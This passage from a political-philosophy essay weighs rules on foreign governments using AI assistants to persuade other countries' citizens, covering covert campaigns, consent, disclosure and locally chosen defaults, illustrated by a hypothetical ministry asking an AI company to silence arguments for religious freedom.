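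To enforce such a ban, auditors would have to test the assistants. Suppose an assistant inserts a foreign government's argument into one in every 200 answers about public office. An auditor who asks 600 such questions has about a 95% chance of seeing the argument at least once. To prove that someone ordered it, the auditor would also need the supplier's instructions to the model and the training records, because an ordinary default could produce the same sentence. Usually only the supplier's own government can force the supplier to hand these over, and it will not do so if it ordered the campaign.

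Prior consent would give the receiving government the most control. Under the satellite model, a supplier would need Kazanistan's agreement before offering its assistant there. The government could negotiate for better support for the local language or a longer notice period before the service ends. It could also demand that the assistant say nothing about the government's critics, who would have no part in the talks. The rule would apply poorly to open-weight models. Like a satellite signal that spills over a border, they can reach a country where the developer offers no service, because anyone can download them.

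A right to locally chosen defaults would address influence that nobody intends. Suppliers would have to let public bodies, schools and associations in each country write their own defaults, and let each user choose between those and the supplier's. Teachers in Kazanistan might write a default that has the AI open letters to elders formally, and a minority faith might write another. Public money would pay for writing the defaults and for local material to train models on, as it already pays for European films.

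Most people never change a default setting, so whoever chose the default would have considerable power. A single official default would also make Kazanistanis more like each other, just as giving each country its own AI model would. Letting people choose among several defaults would reduce this effect but not remove it. A small country might also lack the bargaining power to make a supplier cooperate. A treaty could help, but only if it stopped the supplier's government from treating the country's demand as a trade barrier, which the 2005 convention does not do.

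Quotas suit songs and films better than they suit an AI assistant's answers, because a regulator can count songs and films. Radio quotas were associated with higher sales for domestic artists. The EU's quota for streaming catalogues makes European works available but doesn't ensure that people watch them.

Exclusion is simpler to apply, and liberal governments use it too. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. It banned four more outlets in 2024, and Russia responded by blocking 81 European ones. A country would lose much more by excluding an AI assistant than by excluding a television channel.

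### The case for limits

A people governs itself only if its members' decisions are their own. The law protects a state's choice of cultural system from coercion, but deception can defeat that choice just as well. If a secret foreign campaign changed the outcome of Kazanistan's referendum on its reserved offices, Kazanistanis would not really have decided the matter themselves. Macedo would have reason to object even if the reform were good.

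Domestic politicians also deceive voters, and few people conclude that an outside body should police every campaign. But Kazanistan's courts can punish its own politicians and its representative bodies can call them to account, while neither can do much about an official in another country's foreign ministry.

The two sides would also be very unequal, because the dominant power could hold a separate conversation with every adult in Kazanistan, while Kazanistan could not do the same without the dominant power's models. Critics of limits can reply that Kazanistan should have access to a comparable model, so that its people hear both sides. But people can answer a secret campaign only if they know about it, so this argument supports disclosure.

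Covert political argument had only a small effect in the eight-week experiment, but a ban on secret campaigns could still be worth having, even if it only rarely changed the result of a close vote, because it would place little burden on open speakers.

### The case against limits

The people who most need foreign arguments are often those whose own government will not listen to them. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in the United States, toured Britain and Ireland from 1845 to 1847 to build foreign pressure against slavery. British abolitionists also tried to persuade Americans to end it. A rule of prior consent would have let the government of a slaveholding country decide whether its people heard them.

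This argument is strong against prior consent and exclusion but weak against a ban on secret government campaigns, because Douglass spoke under his own name and his audiences knew what he wanted. Some dissidents need to hide who they are, so a ban should apply to governments and those acting for them but leave private people free to write anonymously.

Critics also fear that rulers would misuse any rule. The 1936 convention protected each member's "internal order", and almost any demand for equal rights can look like a threat to that. A rule that lets Kazanistan block foreign persuasion also lets its government decide what counts as foreign persuasion, whereas a rule that bars the dominant power from secret campaigns gives Kazanistan's government no new power over its own people. The government could still accuse dissidents of joining such a campaign, so an agreement should rule out punishing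 listeners or blocking a whole service in response to a breach. Governments might resist this limit, since Belgium, Spain and the Soviet Union all insisted on keeping their own countermeasures.

A rule that binds only governments and their agents leaves private firms free to persuade. Rawls accepts something similar when he lets private persons fund liberal causes abroad. This exemption matters a great deal when a few firms supply most assistants, because a firm that already shares its government's aims can promote them without instructions. Ending the exemption would require the government to supervise what its firms say, which is the problem France met with broadcasting. It seems better to keep the exemption and have firms publish the values they train their models to promote, so that Kazanistanis can take those values into account when they choose a supplier.

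### What a rule on persuasion would miss

Even if every government obeyed a complete ban on covert and manipulative persuasion, the office worker in Pune would still accept the suggested wording for her leave request, and letters in Kazanistan and America would still grow more alike. A shared default makes writing more alike without anyone trying to persuade anyone. A disclosure rule would not help either, because there would be no government direction to disclose.

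The line is less clear once a supplier knows what its default does. Suppose researchers show that an assistant is leading young Kazanistanis to leave their parents out of decisions about marriage, and the supplier keeps the default because users like it. A rule based on intention would not cover this case, since the supplier is only trying to satisfy its customers. A rule based on effects would, but it would also cover a foreign novel or university course that changed how people thought about marriage. Young's duty to listen and negotiate suits this case better, and the two sides could negotiate over locally chosen defaults.

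None of the six options does much to limit the use of incentives. Most offers are made openly, so disclosure adds little. A country that joins a coalition to get AI chips has agreed to the terms, and the embargo on Nicaragua shows how much economic pressure the law permits. Canada gave up its 15% rule without anyone deceiving its voters. To limit this kind of pressure, governments would need trade and supply rules, such as a minimum notice period before anyone cuts off an essential AI service. They might also agree not to retaliate against cultural measures that leave foreign works available.

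A rule on persuasion would therefore do more to protect particular decisions, such as a referendum, than to keep everyday life distinct.

### A government asks for silence on religious freedom

Suppose Kazanistan's ministry of religious affairs writes to the foreign company whose assistant most Kazanistanis use. The ministry complains that the assistant criticizes the rule reserving certain offices for believers of one faith, and asks the company to stop the assistant from defending religious freedom to users in the country.

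The request covers several kinds of conversation. A student asks for the arguments on both sides before a debate. A civil servant asks for help with a promotion application, and the assistant adds a paragraph about why the rule is unjust. A woman considering a change of faith asks what would happen to her under the law. A member of a minority faith asks for help with a petition to open the offices.

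The ministry can fairly complain about the civil servant's conversation, because he did not ask for the argument. The company could agree to stop adding unrequested arguments and, when someone asks about the rule, could have the assistant explain how Kazanistan's own jurists defend it. The assistant should keep answering the student and the woman, who may be in danger if she gets the law wrong.

Refusing to help with the petition would also undermine Kazanistan's claim to respect as a decent people, because its officials cannot seriously answer dissenters whom the ministry stops from making their case.

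The Covenant would support the company if Kazanistan has joined it. The ministry might argue that silence protects public morals, but the UN committee that monitors the Covenant has said that such limits must not be based on only one tradition. But Rawls's list of basic human rights is shorter than the Covenant's, so Kazanistan could be decent by his standard without having accepted these duties.

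The outcome depends on the rules between the two countries. If the rules don't limit persuasion, the company can refuse, but the ministry can threaten to block the assistant, and the company may quietly give way, as Star TV did. If the rules require prior consent, the ministry can make silence a condition of approval.

A ban on covert persuasion by foreign states would decide the matter only if the dominant power had secretly told the company to promote religious freedom. A disclosure rule could help more if it covered instructions from the receiving government as well as from foreign ones. The company would then have to publish the ministry's letter and tell users when it had left something out. OpenAI already promises, in its policy on localized versions of ChatGPT, to tell users when it has left something out because a law requires it.

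If defaults were chosen locally, the ministry could write one that explains the reserved offices sympathetically and mentions reform only if a user asks. A minority faith could write another. The ministry would influence how the subject first comes up, but it could not stop anyone from asking for the other side. This seems the fairest answer to the ministry's complaint, as long as people can choose a default without the government learning which one they chose.

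The dominant power's government could make things worse by pressuring Kazanistan to leave the assistant unrestricted. If it threatened tariffs, for example, many Kazanistanis would see religious freedom as a foreign demand, and reformers would look like foreign agents. It could help reformers more by openly stating its view and offering visas to people in danger.

If the company refuses, the ministry can still block the assistant, download an open-weight model and train it to avoid the subject. No rule about foreign persuasion would then protect the woman who is thinking of changing her faith, because her own government would be deciding what she may hear.
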